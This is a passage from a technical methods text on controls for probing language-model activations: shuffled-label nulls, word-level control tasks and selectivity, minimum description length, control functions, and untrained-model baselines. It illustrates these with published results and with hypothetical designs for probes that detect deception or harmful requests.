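The Alzheimer's task has more segments but a null seven times as wide. The reason is that its labels vary only between people. For scores unrelated to the labels, the standard deviation of AUROC over independent examples is

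$$\sqrt{\frac{n_+ + n_- + 1}{12\,n_+ n_-}}$$

With 36 patients and 29 healthy people, this gives 0.073, the same as the null Zare observed. If all 13,170 segments had been independent, it would be about 0.005. An AUROC of 0.6 on this task would be about 1.3 standard deviations above chance if we correctly treat people as the independent units, but about 20 if we treat segments that way. The same problem arises when a probe reads every token of a few dozen transcripts and each label applies to a whole transcript, because tokens from the same transcript aren't independent examples.

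In other designs, each item appears with every label. *Knowing Before Answering* (Huq, Child and colleagues, 2026) probed 16 language models for whether a set of documents answered a question, failed to answer it, or gave conflicting answers. Each of the 2,391 questions appears three times, once with each label, and all three versions stay on the same side of the split. A suitable permutation test would shuffle the three labels within each question, because shuffling across questions could label all three versions "conflict", which the design rules out.

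### Shuffling within a token position

In language models, position can predict a label too. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) had two models write out their reasoning on 25 tasks. They copied the activations at each reasoning token into a second run, where the model had to answer immediately. They labeled the copied activations "recovering" if the second run gave the right answer and "failed" if it didn't.

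Linear probes predicted this label with a mean AUROC of 0.836 for LLaMA 3.1 8B and 0.796 for Qwen 2.5 7B. Mehrafarin and Konstas kept each question's tokens within a single fold, so the probes couldn't succeed by memorizing questions. But activations from early in the reasoning recover the answer more often than later ones, so a probe could do fairly well by detecting how far into the reasoning a token was.

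To test this, they shuffled the real labels among tokens at the same position, separately in each fold. This kept each position's success rate but randomized which questions succeeded there. The refitted probes scored 0.552 on average for LLaMA and 0.532 for Qwen, giving mean selectivities of 0.284 and 0.263. Position therefore explains only a small part of the result. Shuffling labels freely across positions couldn't have shown this, because it would also have destroyed the link between label and position.

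These figures may slightly overstate selectivity, because the shuffled probes reused the penalty chosen for the real ones and might have scored a little higher with their own. The paper also reports that selectivity was positive for all 50 probes, but positive selectivity isn't always evidence of a signal. Qwen's probe for a task on causal judgments had an AUROC of 0.524, and its selectivity of 0.042 arises mostly because the shuffled probe scored about 0.48, below the chance level of 0.5.

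Shuffling the labels separately at each position breaks up the sequence of labels that belongs to one question. Suppose some questions are easy, and activations from anywhere in their reasoning tend to recover the answer. A probe that recognized easy questions would then beat this null at every position without distinguishing good reasoning steps from bad ones. Comparing only tokens from the same question would show whether the probe distinguishes reasoning steps or only recognizes easy questions.

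Mehrafarin and Konstas used a different unit again, the whole task, when they tested probes on tasks the probes weren't trained on. For LLaMA, the mean AUROC was 0.71 between tasks of the same reasoning type and 0.65 between tasks of different types. The 600 ordered pairs of tasks all come from the same 25 tasks, so the pairs aren't independent. Mehrafarin and Konstas therefore shuffled the reasoning types across tasks instead of pairs, and none of 100,000 shuffles produced a difference as large as the real one.

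### Why a null at chance proves little

Suppose the examples are independent, the split is clean, and the researcher shuffles the labels individually. *Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* points out that dividing independent, identically distributed data without regard to their values leaves the two parts independent. The shuffled held-out labels are then unrelated to both what the probe has learned and the held-out activations.

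The accuracy formula above therefore applies to any probe. With balanced classes, $\pi = 0.5$ and the expected accuracy is 0.5 whatever the value of $q$. Nothing in the formula depends on the probe's size or flexibility. A large neural network could memorize every shuffled label in the training set, score 100% there, and still average 50% on held-out texts. (Permuting a fixed list of labels makes them very slightly dependent, because a positive label placed in the training set is no longer available for the test set. This can pull the average just below 0.5.)

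With held-out people and clean folds, extra capacity could not have raised the average shuffled score, so a null at chance does not show that the probe was simple. Zare presents label permutation as a way to tell whether a score reflects the labels or only the probe's capacity on high-dimensional data. Here the control checked the folds and the sampling noise instead, which is still useful. Capacity shows up in training scores, or in control tasks, where a word keeps the same random label in training and test data and memorizing it raises the test score.

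A null at chance also doesn't show that the probe reads the intended concept. Beating the null shows only that the labels are statistically linked to the activations, and that link can come from length, topic or source. In Zare's study, probes on all five EEG networks could tell which of two datasets a recording came from with an AUROC of 1.000, while shuffled labels gave averages of 0.488 to 0.506. The datasets differed in equipment, processing, population and diagnoses, so Zare claims only that the probes detect the dataset. The permutation test would have given the same result if a researcher had labelled one dataset "ill" and the other "healthy". Probes that separate harmful prompts from harmless ones drawn from another source have the same problem, which Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts revealed and shuffling would not have.

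Subtracting a null of 0.5 at every layer also leaves the shape of a depth curve unchanged. It can't show that the embeddings already separated the classes, as with Leung's sentiment probe.

In *To See or To Please*, Hong and Quan (2026) ran this kind of control on vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They trained probes at every layer to tell whether the model had received a real image or a black one of the same size. Accuracy reached at least 0.99 at the best layer in all nine models, and in eight of them it was at least 0.996 from the first layer. For three models, Hong and Quan also took the activations from real images only, assigned half of them to each class at random, and trained the same probe. Its accuracy was no higher than 0.53 at any layer of the three models.

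The random labels don't answer the objection Hong and Quan use them to address, that any two sets of inputs might be easy to separate in a model's activations, because two random halves of one set of images have the same distribution. A better check would compare two different sets of ordinary photographs. If the probe also separated those at 0.99, its success with black images would mean much less. Hong and Quan's test with random noise in place of black images is more informative because it shows that the result doesn't depend on the image being black. Their main conclusion, that the activations register that the image is missing, is also modest. But a black rectangle and a photograph are so different that a high score at the first layer is hardly surprising, and the random labels add little to that result.

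Their remaining model, Llama-3.2-11B-Vision, had an accuracy of 0.19 at the first layer, which the paper describes as chance. Chance for two balanced classes is 0.5, and with 2,000 examples the standard error is only about 0.01. A different shuffle might explain this odd result. The likely cause is that each question appears twice, with identical activations and opposite labels. This model brings in the image through separate cross-attention layers, so before the first of those, a question should produce the same activations with either image. If the two copies fall in different folds, a probe that has memorized the training copy will get the held-out copy wrong. Perfect memorization would give an accuracy of about 0.10.

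The random-label control could not have revealed this because it excluded both the black-image copies and this model. Randomly swapping the two labels within each question would still leave the copies with opposite labels. If the explanation is right, the null at the first layer would then also fall well below 0.5.

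## Control tasks and selectivity

To measure how much a probe can memorize, Hewitt and Liang attached each random label to a word instead of to an example, so that a probe could learn the labels in training and reuse them at test time. Shuffled labels can't measure this, because memorizing them doesn't help on held-out texts.

### One random label for each word

Their main task was part-of-speech tagging. A probe takes the activation at one word in a sentence and predicts which of 45 tags, such as singular noun or past-tense verb, the word has there. The sentences came from the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of hand-annotated English. The activations came from ELMo, a recurrent language model from 2018 with two layers above its word embeddings.

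For the control task, Hewitt and Liang drew one random tag for each word type, meaning each distinct word in the vocabulary, and gave that tag to every occurrence of the word. They drew tags in proportion to their real frequencies, so the two tasks had a similar class balance. An invented example shows how this differs from ordinary shuffling:

| Occurrence of "run" | Real tag | Control label | Shuffled label |
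|---|---|---|---|
| Training: "a long run" | noun | adverb | verb |
| Training: "they run" | verb | adverb | noun |
| Held out: "we run daily" | verb | adverb | preposition |

A probe that can identify the word "run" and has memorized its control label, "adverb", will predict that label correctly on held-out data, but it can predict a shuffled label correctly only by chance.

Memorization helps only with words that occurred in training, which puts a ceiling on control accuracy:

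$$A_{\max} = s + (1-s)\,a$$

Here $s$ is the share of held-out occurrences whose word type also appears in the training data, and $a$ is the accuracy of guessing on the rest. If $s$ is 0.97 and $a$ is 0.1, the ceiling is 0.973. If the training and test sets share no word types, $s$ is 0 and the ceiling falls to chance, so a control task is useless on such a split.

Selectivity is the difference between the two accuracies:

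$$\text{Selectivity} = A_{\text{real}} - A_{\text{control}}$$

Hewitt and Liang compared several probes on ELMo's first layer:

| Probe | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, weight matrix limited to rank 10 | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units, 40% dropout | 97.5 | 93.4 | 4.1 |
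| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

Replacing the linear probe with a network that has a hidden layer raises accuracy by 0.1 points on the real task and 21.6 points on the control task. The two probes would look interchangeable from accuracy on the real task alone. Even the linear probe memorizes a good deal, partly because a few common words make up much of any text.

Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the probe during training, was the usual way to restrain a probe at the time, but it didn't improve selectivity. Cutting the hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 did, and it barely reduced accuracy on the real tags. Training on fewer sentences also improved selectivity, which suggests that probes need fewer examples to learn real tags than to memorize random ones.

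A selectivity of 4.5 means that the network could have reached a high score by memorizing words, but it doesn't show that the network did so. Hewitt and Liang compared the network's errors with the linear probe's. The network often mislabeled singular names ending in "s", such as "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co.", as plural, and the linear probe did so much less. They hypothesize that the network was flexible enough to combine separate cues for "plural" and "proper noun" into a tag that the activations themselves did not support. This is a plausible reading of a few examples.

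### Random labels without the words

Later descriptions often leave out the word types. Barez and colleagues write that a control task "assigns random labels to inputs", and their first recommended standard for probing is to report control-task baselines. A researcher following that description literally would give each example its own random label, which is a shuffled-label null. Selectivity would then be the probe's accuracy on the real labels minus chance. On balanced yes/no labels, a probe with 95% accuracy would have a selectivity of about 45 points whether it was linear or had a million parameters.

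Belinkov also describes the method as randomizing the labels, but says it tests memorization of word types. The selectivity figures cited in earlier sections, from Mehrafarin and Konstas and from Leung, both came from shuffled labels, so neither measures the probe's capacity to memorize.

Some papers assign a random label to each distinct word, as Hewitt and Liang did, including two that this section returns to, one on prompting and one on 25 language models. A reader can usually tell which version of the control task a paper used from the control scores. If the scores are at chance for every layer and probe size, the labels were probably assigned at random to each example, or the training and test sets shared no words.

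### ELMo's two layers

Several studies had found that probes tagged parts of speech better from ELMo's first layer than from its second. Hewitt and Liang reproduced this result and then added the control task. The control column here is the accuracy on the real task minus the selectivity they report.

| Probe | Layer | Real task | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1 | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
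| Linear | 2 | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| One hidden layer | 1 | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer | 2 | 97.0 | 88.2 | 8.8 |

With the linear probe, accuracy is 0.6 points higher on layer 1 than on layer 2, but selectivity is 5.4 points higher on layer 2. Hewitt and Liang's explanation is that many words nearly always take the same part-of-speech tag, so a probe can do well by identifying the word. Words are easier to identify from layer 1 because it is closer to the word embeddings. This could explain the higher accuracy on layer 1 even if that layer doesn't represent parts of speech any better.

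The same problem affects any ranking of layers by accuracy when individual words correlate with the label. The probe can use both the concept and the word to predict the label, and how easily it can decode each one changes with depth. If accuracy drops in the late layers, the concept might have become harder to decode, or only the words might have.

The result doesn't establish that layer 2 is better, though. From layer 1 to layer 2, the linear probe's real accuracy falls by 0.6 points and its control accuracy by 6.0, so selectivity rises only because control accuracy drops. Hewitt and Liang leave open which layer is better.

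They describe the second layer as more selective across all probes and both tasks, but their numbers don't quite support this. Their second task was to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigns each word type to attach to itself, the first word or the last word, and keeps that assignment throughout. With a bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using a single matrix, selectivity was 6.7 on layer 1 and 6.2 on layer 2.

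### Selectivity by depth in 25 models

In *Model Internal Sleuthing* (also circulated as *Echoes of BERT*), Li and Subramani (2025) ran control tasks across the layers of 25 models, from BERT to models with 8 billion parameters. They probed for a word's inflection (plural, past tense and so on) and its lexeme, the base form that "walk" and "walked" share. At each layer they trained a linear probe and a network with 64 hidden units. For the control task, they gave each distinct word form a random class label.

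These are the linear probe's results for English inflection in three of the models. The control rows again show accuracy minus selectivity, and depth runs from the embeddings (0%) to the last layer.

| Model | Score | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | Accuracy | 0.934 | 0.971 | 0.977 | 0.966 | 0.951 |
| | Control | 0.586 | 0.485 | 0.421 | 0.370 | 0.342 |
| | Selectivity | 0.348 | 0.486 | 0.556 | 0.596 | 0.609 |
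| Pythia-6.9B | Accuracy | 0.942 | 0.982 | 0.974 | 0.966 | 0.953 |
| | Control | 0.925 | 0.635 | 0.558 | 0.509 | 0.469 |
| | Selectivity | 0.017 | 0.347 | 0.416 | 0.457 | 0.484 |
| Llama-3-8B | Accuracy | 0.912 | 0.971 | 0.974 | 0.976 | 0.962 |
| | Control | 0.871 | 0.455 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.465 |
| | Selectivity | 0.041 | 0.516 | 0.482 | 0.474 | 0.497 |

In Llama-3-8B, selectivity rises from 0.04 to 0.52 in the first quarter of the network, but 88% of that rise comes from a fall in control accuracy. Accuracy on the inflection task is already 0.912 at the embeddings and rises by only 0.059. Someone who plotted only selectivity might wrongly conclude that inflection emerges in those layers. In Pythia-6.9B, selectivity rises until the last layer, while accuracy peaks a quarter of the way through the network and then declines.

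Li and Subramani conclude from these results that inflection is readable throughout the network while word identity gets harder to read with depth. The results support that conclusion, but they would not support a claim that the model builds up inflection layer by layer, even though the selectivity curve has the shape we would expect from such a build-up.

The linear probes were usually more selective than the networks, as with ELMo. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, however, the network was more selective at every depth listed, by 0.105 at the 25% mark. This is probably because the network trained badly. At the embeddings it classified only 66.6% of inflections correctly, against 91.3% for the linear probe. A probe that trains badly also memorizes badly, which can raise its selectivity.

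For lexemes, by contrast, the linear probe's accuracy was mostly between 0.83 and 0.98 at the embeddings and fell with depth, and selectivity in English never exceeded 0.19. Li and Subramani infer from this that surface correlations explain most of the early accuracy. A simpler explanation is that the lexeme task already resembles its control task. "Walked" nearly always belongs to the lexeme "walk", so both tasks require the probe to map a word form to a fixed label. The real task is easier only because related forms share a label.

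The other languages fit this explanation. Chinese words hardly inflect, so they have few related forms that could share a label, and the linear probe's lexeme selectivity stays within about 0.003 of zero. Russian words inflect heavily, and selectivity reaches 0.22. A probe will therefore have low selectivity for any label that the word itself determines. For example, a probe for whether a word is a slur would have low selectivity however well the model represented slurs.

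### What control accuracy measures

Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks as tasks that "can only be learned by the probe itself". If that were strictly true, control accuracy would depend on the probe and not on the activations. In *Probing via Prompting*, Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tested this on GPT-2 with two ordinary probes and a method that has no separate classifier. For that method, they trained a short prefix of artificial tokens to make GPT-2 itself output the tag.

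| Method | Real, trained GPT-2 | Control, trained GPT-2 | Selectivity | Control, random weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 94.3 | 74.5 | 19.8 | 7.7 |
| Network with hidden layers | 94.0 | 69.6 | 24.4 | 45.7 |
| Linear | 89.6 | 48.8 | 40.8 | 35.8 |

Randomizing GPT-2's weights lowered control accuracy for all three methods, even though the labels and the probes' designs stayed the same. Control accuracy therefore depends partly on how easily a probe can identify words from the activations. Prompting has the lowest selectivity, which should rank it as the best method at learning arbitrary labels, but it learned almost nothing on the random model.

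This matters more for comparing layers than for comparing probes. Two probes trained on the same layer receive the same activations, so a difference in their control accuracy reflects the probes. Across layers, the activations also change, so selectivity mixes the effects of the probes and the activations.

Suppose an activation vector consists of two blocks, one encoding the part of speech and the other encoding the word. A probe scores 97% on the real task and 90% on the control task, for a selectivity of 7 points. A later layer deletes only the word block. Real accuracy stays at 97%, but control accuracy drops to 20%, so selectivity rises to 77 points even though the representation of parts of speech has not changed.

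In this example, selectivity helps the researcher interpret the score at the later layer. The probe can't have relied on recognizing words there, so its score of 97 is better evidence for the concept. But this doesn't establish where the concept arises. A paper that uses control tasks across layers should plot the real and control accuracies as separate curves, since a plot of only the difference doesn't show which of them changed.

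### Description length

An alternative to limiting the probe's capacity is to charge for it. Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, imagine a sender who has both the activations and the labels, and a receiver who has only the activations. They then count how many bits the sender needs to transmit the labels. If the two already share a probe that assigns probability $p(y_i \mid h_i)$ to the correct label of example $i$, the cost is

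$$L = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log_2 p(y_i \mid h_i)$$

If the probe gives the correct label a probability of 0.5, sending that label takes one bit. If it gives 0.9, sending the label takes 0.15 bits. But the receiver doesn't start with a trained probe, so the total must also account for communicating one. Voita and Titov calculate this total in two ways.

In the online code, the sender transmits the labels in blocks. The receiver retrains the probe after each block, and the sender uses the updated probe to encode the next one. With $K$ possible labels, blocks ending at examples $t_1 < t_2 < \dots < t_S = n$, and $p_{\theta_j}$ for the probe trained on the first $t_j$ examples, the length is

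$$L_{\text{online}} = t_1\log_2 K - \sum_{j=1}^{S-1}\ \sum_{i=t_j+1}^{t_{j+1}} \log_2 p_{\theta_j}(y_i \mid h_i)$$

The first block takes the full $\log_2 K$ bits per label to encode because no probe has been trained yet. For eight yes/no labels in blocks that end at examples 2, 4 and 8, the first block takes 2 bits. If the concept is easy enough that the probe gives correct labels a probability of 0.9 after two examples, the total is $2 + 6 \times 0.152 = 2.9$ bits. If the probe needs four examples to reach 0.9 and gives correct labels a probability of 0.5 until then, the total is $2 + 2 + 4 \times 0.152 = 4.6$ bits. The final probe is equally good in both cases, so its accuracy would not distinguish them.

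The variational code charges for the probe's weights directly. The sender and receiver agree on a prior distribution $\alpha$ over the weights, and training produces a distribution $\beta$ over them:

$$L_{\text{var}} = \text{KL}(\beta \,\|\, \alpha) + \mathbb{E}_{\beta}[L_\theta]$$

Here $L_\theta$ is the label codelength $L$ from above for a probe with weights $\theta$, and the formula averages it over $\beta$. The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training had to move the weights from the prior. A simple rule needs little movement, so it adds few bits. The online code is easier to use because it only requires training an ordinary probe on growing portions of the data.

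Voita and Titov applied both codes to Hewitt and Liang's tasks, using a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 units. These are the results with the online code, in kilobits:

| ELMo layer | Real accuracy | Control accuracy | Real code | Control code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (embeddings) | 93.7 | 96.3 | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5 | 91.9 | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3 | 89.4 | 115 | 717 |

At layer 0, the probe is more accurate on the control task than on the real one, giving a selectivity of −2.6. The embeddings contain no context, so the probe can't tell "run" the noun from "run" the verb. That limits the real score but not the control score, since a word's control label is always the same. The real tags still have a much shorter description length, because they follow patterns that many words share, whereas the probe has to learn each control label separately. Accuracy therefore wrongly suggests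 that the control labels are more regular than the real tags.

On the real task, layer 1 has a shorter code than layer 2 (85 kilobits against 103 with the variational code), which agrees with the ranking by accuracy. But subtracting the real code from the control code gives 419 kilobits for layer 1 and 602 for layer 2, which agrees with the ranking by selectivity. The ranking of ELMo's layers therefore depends on whether the researcher subtracts a control, not on the choice between accuracy and description length, because the control gets harder with depth on either measure.

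Voita and Titov also repeated the experiment with ten probe settings and found description length more stable than accuracy. They point out that smaller probes and less training data, the two remedies Hewitt and Liang found effective, are informal versions of the variational and online codes. Description length removes the need to choose a probe size by hand.

Minimum description length probing doesn't remove the need for a text baseline. A label that depends on a few words will have a short code at every layer, including the embeddings, so a plot of code length by layer has to start at layer 0 to be interpretable. Code length also grows with the number of examples, so it is only comparable between layers probed on the same data. With a few hundred labeled texts, which is typical for safety concepts, the early blocks in online coding contain so few examples that the total code length may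 depend heavily on the order of the examples.

### Control functions

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, leave the labels alone and degrade the activations instead. A control function $c$ takes an activation $R$ and discards part of it, for example by replacing the activation at a word with a vector that depends only on the word type. The quantity of interest is how much information about the label $T$ is lost:

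$$\mathcal{G} = I(T;R) - I(T;c(R)) = H(T\mid c(R)) - H(T\mid R)$$

$I$ is mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. $H(T \mid R)$ is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the activation is known. Since $c$ can only discard information, $\mathcal{G}$ can't be negative.

Neither uncertainty is directly measurable, so Pimentel and colleagues train one probe on $R$ and another on $c(R)$ and compare their average losses in bits. If the probe on word types has a loss of 0.40 bits per word and the probe on activations has 0.25, the estimated gain $\tilde{\mathcal{G}}$ is 0.15. Each loss overstates the true uncertainty by the divergence between the true label probabilities and the probe's predictions. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, give the resulting error as

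$$\mathcal{G} - \tilde{\mathcal{G}} = \text{KL}_R - \text{KL}_{c(R)}$$

The errors cancel if both probes fit equally well. If the probe on the full activations fits worse, the estimate is too low and may be negative.

Pimentel and colleagues studied multilingual BERT in eleven languages and found that it encoded at most 12% more information about syntax than the word types did. For parts of speech, the estimate for BERT exceeded the control in fewer than half of the languages. Since the true gain can't be negative, any shortfall must come from imperfect estimates. The results suggest that context adds little to what the word already reveals about its part of speech, which makes the task a poor test of a contextual model.

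With word types as the control, this is a text baseline measured in bits. It has an advantage over selectivity for comparing layers because, with a fixed set of word vectors, the control score is the same at every layer. Any rise in the estimated gain must then come from the probe on the activations.

Pimentel and colleagues also disagree with Hewitt and Liang about capacity. They argue that researchers should use the most powerful probe available, because a more flexible probe gives a better estimate of how much information is present. But they accept that a perfect probe would measure a fact about the language and reveal nothing about the representation. They end by recommending that researchers study how easily a probe can extract a property. A probe's capacity matters again for that question, and description length addresses it more directly than control functions do.

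Belinkov reports that Zhu and Rudzicz found control tasks and control functions almost equivalent, both in theory and in experiments. But their paper is about selecting a probe, so its result doesn't imply that the two methods would rank layers in the same order. The changing control accuracies in ELMo and Llama give reason to doubt that they would.

### A control task for deception

Belinkov observes that it is unclear how to extend control tasks to properties of whole sentences. This is because a control task needs some unit that recurs in both the training and test data. If every text in a deception dataset is different, no held-out text has appeared in training, so $s$ is 0 in the ceiling formula and a control task that labels whole texts is the same as a shuffled-label null.

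The scenario might be that unit. Suppose a dataset has 300 scenarios, such as a used-car sale or an expenses claim, and 20 transcripts of each. The researcher flips a coin for each scenario, gives all 20 transcripts the resulting label, trains on 15 of them and tests on the other five. A probe can score up to 100% by recognizing scenarios, even though the labels have nothing to do with deception.

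A linear probe on 5,120 activation entries could fit almost any labeling of only 300 scenarios. If transcripts of the same scenario have similar activations, control accuracy would be close to 100%, and selectivity would be about zero even for a probe that detected deception perfectly. Part-of-speech tagging avoids this problem because the vocabulary has tens of thousands of word types. A researcher with 300 scenarios would have to restrict the probe, perhaps by first projecting the activations onto their 50 directions of greatest variance, and use the restricted probe for both tasks.

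High control accuracy weakens a probing result only if the scenario predicts the real label. If every scenario has ten honest and ten deceptive transcripts, a probe that only recognizes the scenario scores 50% on the real task. If 18 of the 20 transcripts in each scenario share a label, the same probe scores about 90%, so a real score of 92% and a control score of 95% would be weak evidence that a probe detects deception.

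In that case, holding out whole scenarios and checking whether the probe still reaches 92% is a better test. The control task shows only that the probe could have memorized scenarios, whereas the held-out score shows how well it does when memorizing them can't help. The scenario control is therefore mainly useful when there are too few scenarios to hold any out. Hewitt and Liang's original construction may be more useful for probes that score every token in a transcript, since it isn't practical to hold out words like "I" and "sorry".

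For harmful requests, the natural unit to label at random is the object of the request, such as "bomb" or "bread". The researcher would place 400 such nouns in ten templates each, give each noun a random label, and split the templates so that every noun appears in both training and test prompts. This design is very close to the original and shares a flaw with it. Dangerous nouns have similar embeddings, so the probe can learn most of the real labels from one boundary, but it has to learn the random labels noun by noun. It might score 98% on the real task and 60% on the control task. Its selectivity would be a respectable 38 points, but it could still be detecting only dangerous nouns. Training a probe on the embeddings would reveal this.

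## Comparing with an untrained model

Shuffled labels and control tasks change what the probe has to learn. An untrained-model null instead changes the model, replacing some or all of its trained weights with random ones while keeping the texts, labels and probe the same. If the depth curve looks the same afterwards, training didn't produce it.

Probes can score higher on an untrained model's layers than on its embeddings. *Tool-Call Dependency Structure is Linearly Decodable in LLM Agent Residual Streams* (2026) trains probes to tell which of an AI agent's calls to software tools depend on earlier calls. In a copy of Qwen3-32B with random weights, the probes' AUROC was 0.533 from the embeddings alone and 0.755 from several layers together. Someone who saw only those two figures could report that dependency structure emerges with depth, even though the model was untrained.

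### Why random layers keep information

Suppose a layer only multiplies each activation vector $h$ by a random square matrix $W$. Such a matrix is almost certain to be invertible, so any linear probe with weights $w$ on $h$ has an exact counterpart on $Wh$:

$$\big((W^\top)^{-1}w\big)^\top (Wh) = w^\top h$$

The layer scrambles the vector, but an ideal linear probe works as well on the output as on the input. A probe fitted on limited data may do somewhat worse on the output, because $W$ stretches some directions and shrinks others.

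Real transformer layers also have nonlinear steps, but each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so the embedding is still part of the sum at the last layer. A random embedding for "terrible" has no meaning, but it is the same vector every time the word occurs, so a probe can learn from labeled examples that this vector goes with bad reviews.

Attention spreads information about each word to other positions. With small random weights, attention scores are close to zero, so each token takes roughly equal amounts from every position it can attend to. Its activation contains something like an average of the words at those positions. A probe on a random transformer is therefore partly a word-count classifier, and its score should be close to a text baseline's.

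Information about position also passes through an untrained model. The tool-call paper attributes the untrained model's score of 0.755 to Qwen3's position encoding, which rotates vectors inside attention by an angle that depends on the token's position. The transcripts follow a routine in which the agent finds the user, gets the order, and then changes or cancels it. A classifier given only five numbers about the calls' positions scored 0.792. Adding the untrained activations to those five numbers lowered the score by 0.053, so the activations gave the probe nothing useful beyond position. A linear probe on the trained model scored 0.869.

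### Untrained encoders in 2018

Researchers noticed that random networks could perform well before transformers became dominant. *What you can cram into a single vector* (2018) found that an untrained recurrent network did very well on tests of sentence properties. Zhang and Bowman (2018) then examined where such scores come from in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They point to reservoir computing, an older technique that keeps a random network fixed and trains only a classifier on its output.

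They probed LSTMs, a type of recurrent network, for parts of speech and for supertags, a set of 1,327 labels that describe a word's grammatical role in more detail. The probe had a hidden layer of 1,000 units. The trained model below is a bidirectional language model trained on 63 million sentences.

| Task and share of labeled sentences | Model | Embeddings | Layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
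| Parts of speech, all | Untrained | 90.2 | 93.7 | 90.5 |
| | Trained | 90.6 | 96.7 | 96.9 |
| Parts of speech, 1% | Untrained | 79.1 | 74.5 | 68.7 |
| | Trained | 89.7 | 94.8 | 94.3 |
| Supertags, all | Untrained | 71.6 | 85.4 | 83.5 |
| | Trained | 72.0 | 93.0 | 93.1 |
| Supertags, 1% | Untrained | 59.3 | 60.9 | 54.4 |
| | Trained | 67.5 | 83.9 | 82.9 |

With all the labeled sentences, the untrained model's best part-of-speech score is only 3.2 points below the trained model's. The untrained model's accuracy also rises at layer 1 and falls at layer 2, a pattern that a reader could easily mistake for a finding. Earlier work had found that translation models did better on parts of speech at layer 1 than at layer 2. Zhang and Bowman found the same order in the untrained model, which suggests that the architecture is at least partly responsible.

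For supertags, the trained model gains 21.0 points between the embeddings and layer 1, and the untrained model gains 13.8, so about two thirds of the rise occurs without training. With 1% of the labeled sentences, the trained model gains 16.4 points and the untrained model gains 1.6, about a tenth as much.

Zhang and Bowman's explanation is that the probe recovers the neighboring words from the activations and memorizes which combinations go with which tags. Memorizing them takes a lot of labeled data. To test this explanation, they trained probes to identify a neighboring word from one activation vector. These probes did better on the untrained model than on any trained one, so better access to the neighboring words can't explain the trained models' higher tagging scores.

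This matters for safety concepts, where researchers often have only a few hundred labels. Probes on an untrained model tend to do poorly with so few labels, so beating them is less impressive than it would be with 40,000 labeled sentences. Researchers should at least train both models' probes on the same training set, and preferably compare them at several training set sizes.

### Choosing what to randomize

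| Null | What it leaves intact | Question it answers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Randomize all weights | The architecture, and which tokens occur where | Did training contribute anything? | A new pass over every text for each random draw |
| Keep the embeddings and randomize the blocks | The above, plus learned similarities between words | Did the trained layers add anything to the trained embeddings? | The same |
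| Shuffle the trained weights, or redraw them with the same mean and variance | The architecture and the scale of the weights | Does the score depend on how training arranged the weights, or only on their scale? | The same, and it is easy to shuffle too little |
| Use an early checkpoint | Whatever the model had learned by then | When in training did the gain appear? | Requires saved checkpoints, which many developers don't publish |

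The scale of the random blocks' outputs matters because every layer adds to the same residual stream. If the outputs are tiny compared with the embedding, layer 20 is nearly a copy of layer 0, and if they are huge, the embedding becomes a negligible part of the sum. Neither case is a fair comparison with a trained model whose layers contribute moderate amounts.

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, found signs of this in the Pythia models. They used sparse autoencoders, which split activations into thousands of features, and had a language model explain each feature. They then scored how well the explanations predicted where the features were active. Models with weights redrawn at random, using the mean and variance of the trained weights, resembled the trained model more closely than models with the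 actual starting weights did. Heap and colleagues suspect the reason is the size of the weights, which can change a lot during training.

In Pythia-6.9B, the explanation scores for trained and randomized models overlapped. The scores fell to near chance only when Heap and colleagues gave a token a new random vector at each occurrence, which removed even the information about which token it was. But the trained model's features responded to a wider range of tokens at later layers, while the randomized models' features still responded to only one or a few. This is consistent with random layers preserving information about the tokens without computing much from it.

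Shuffling the trained weights preserves their scale exactly, but some shuffles also preserve the similarities between words. Shuffling the columns of the embedding matrix with one permutation for all words reorders every vector's entries in the same way, so the similarities don't change. To destroy them, a researcher has to draw a separate permutation for each word.

Early checkpoints are the most realistic null but the hardest to interpret. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) added an artificial vector to a model's activations and trained probes to locate it. In one setting, accuracy for a 32-billion-parameter model was 18.3% at step 0 and 76.9% after 8.4 billion training tokens. But at some strengths of the added vector, an early checkpoint scored better than the checkpoint at the end of the first training stage. So a later checkpoint may not beat an earlier one even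 when training produced the effect.

Some studies keep the blocks random but train new embeddings for the task, which makes the null much stronger. *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers* (2024) found that random transformers can learn a range of tasks when only the input and output embeddings are trainable. This null is fair if the probe of the pretrained model also has trainable embeddings, but it is too strong for an ordinary probe on frozen activations.

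*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* also lists random rotations of the activations as a null that takes little compute. Rotation doesn't change the results of a linear probe that the researcher refits afterward, because the best weights rotate with the activations and the usual penalty on their length stays the same. Rotations are useful only for testing claims about individual activation entries or a fixed direction.

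### One hundred random networks

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes its name from a 2009 study in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found spots in the salmon's brain that predicted the emotional situations, because it did not correct for the number of spots tested. In the paper's analogous experiment, a probe on a fully randomized BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance.

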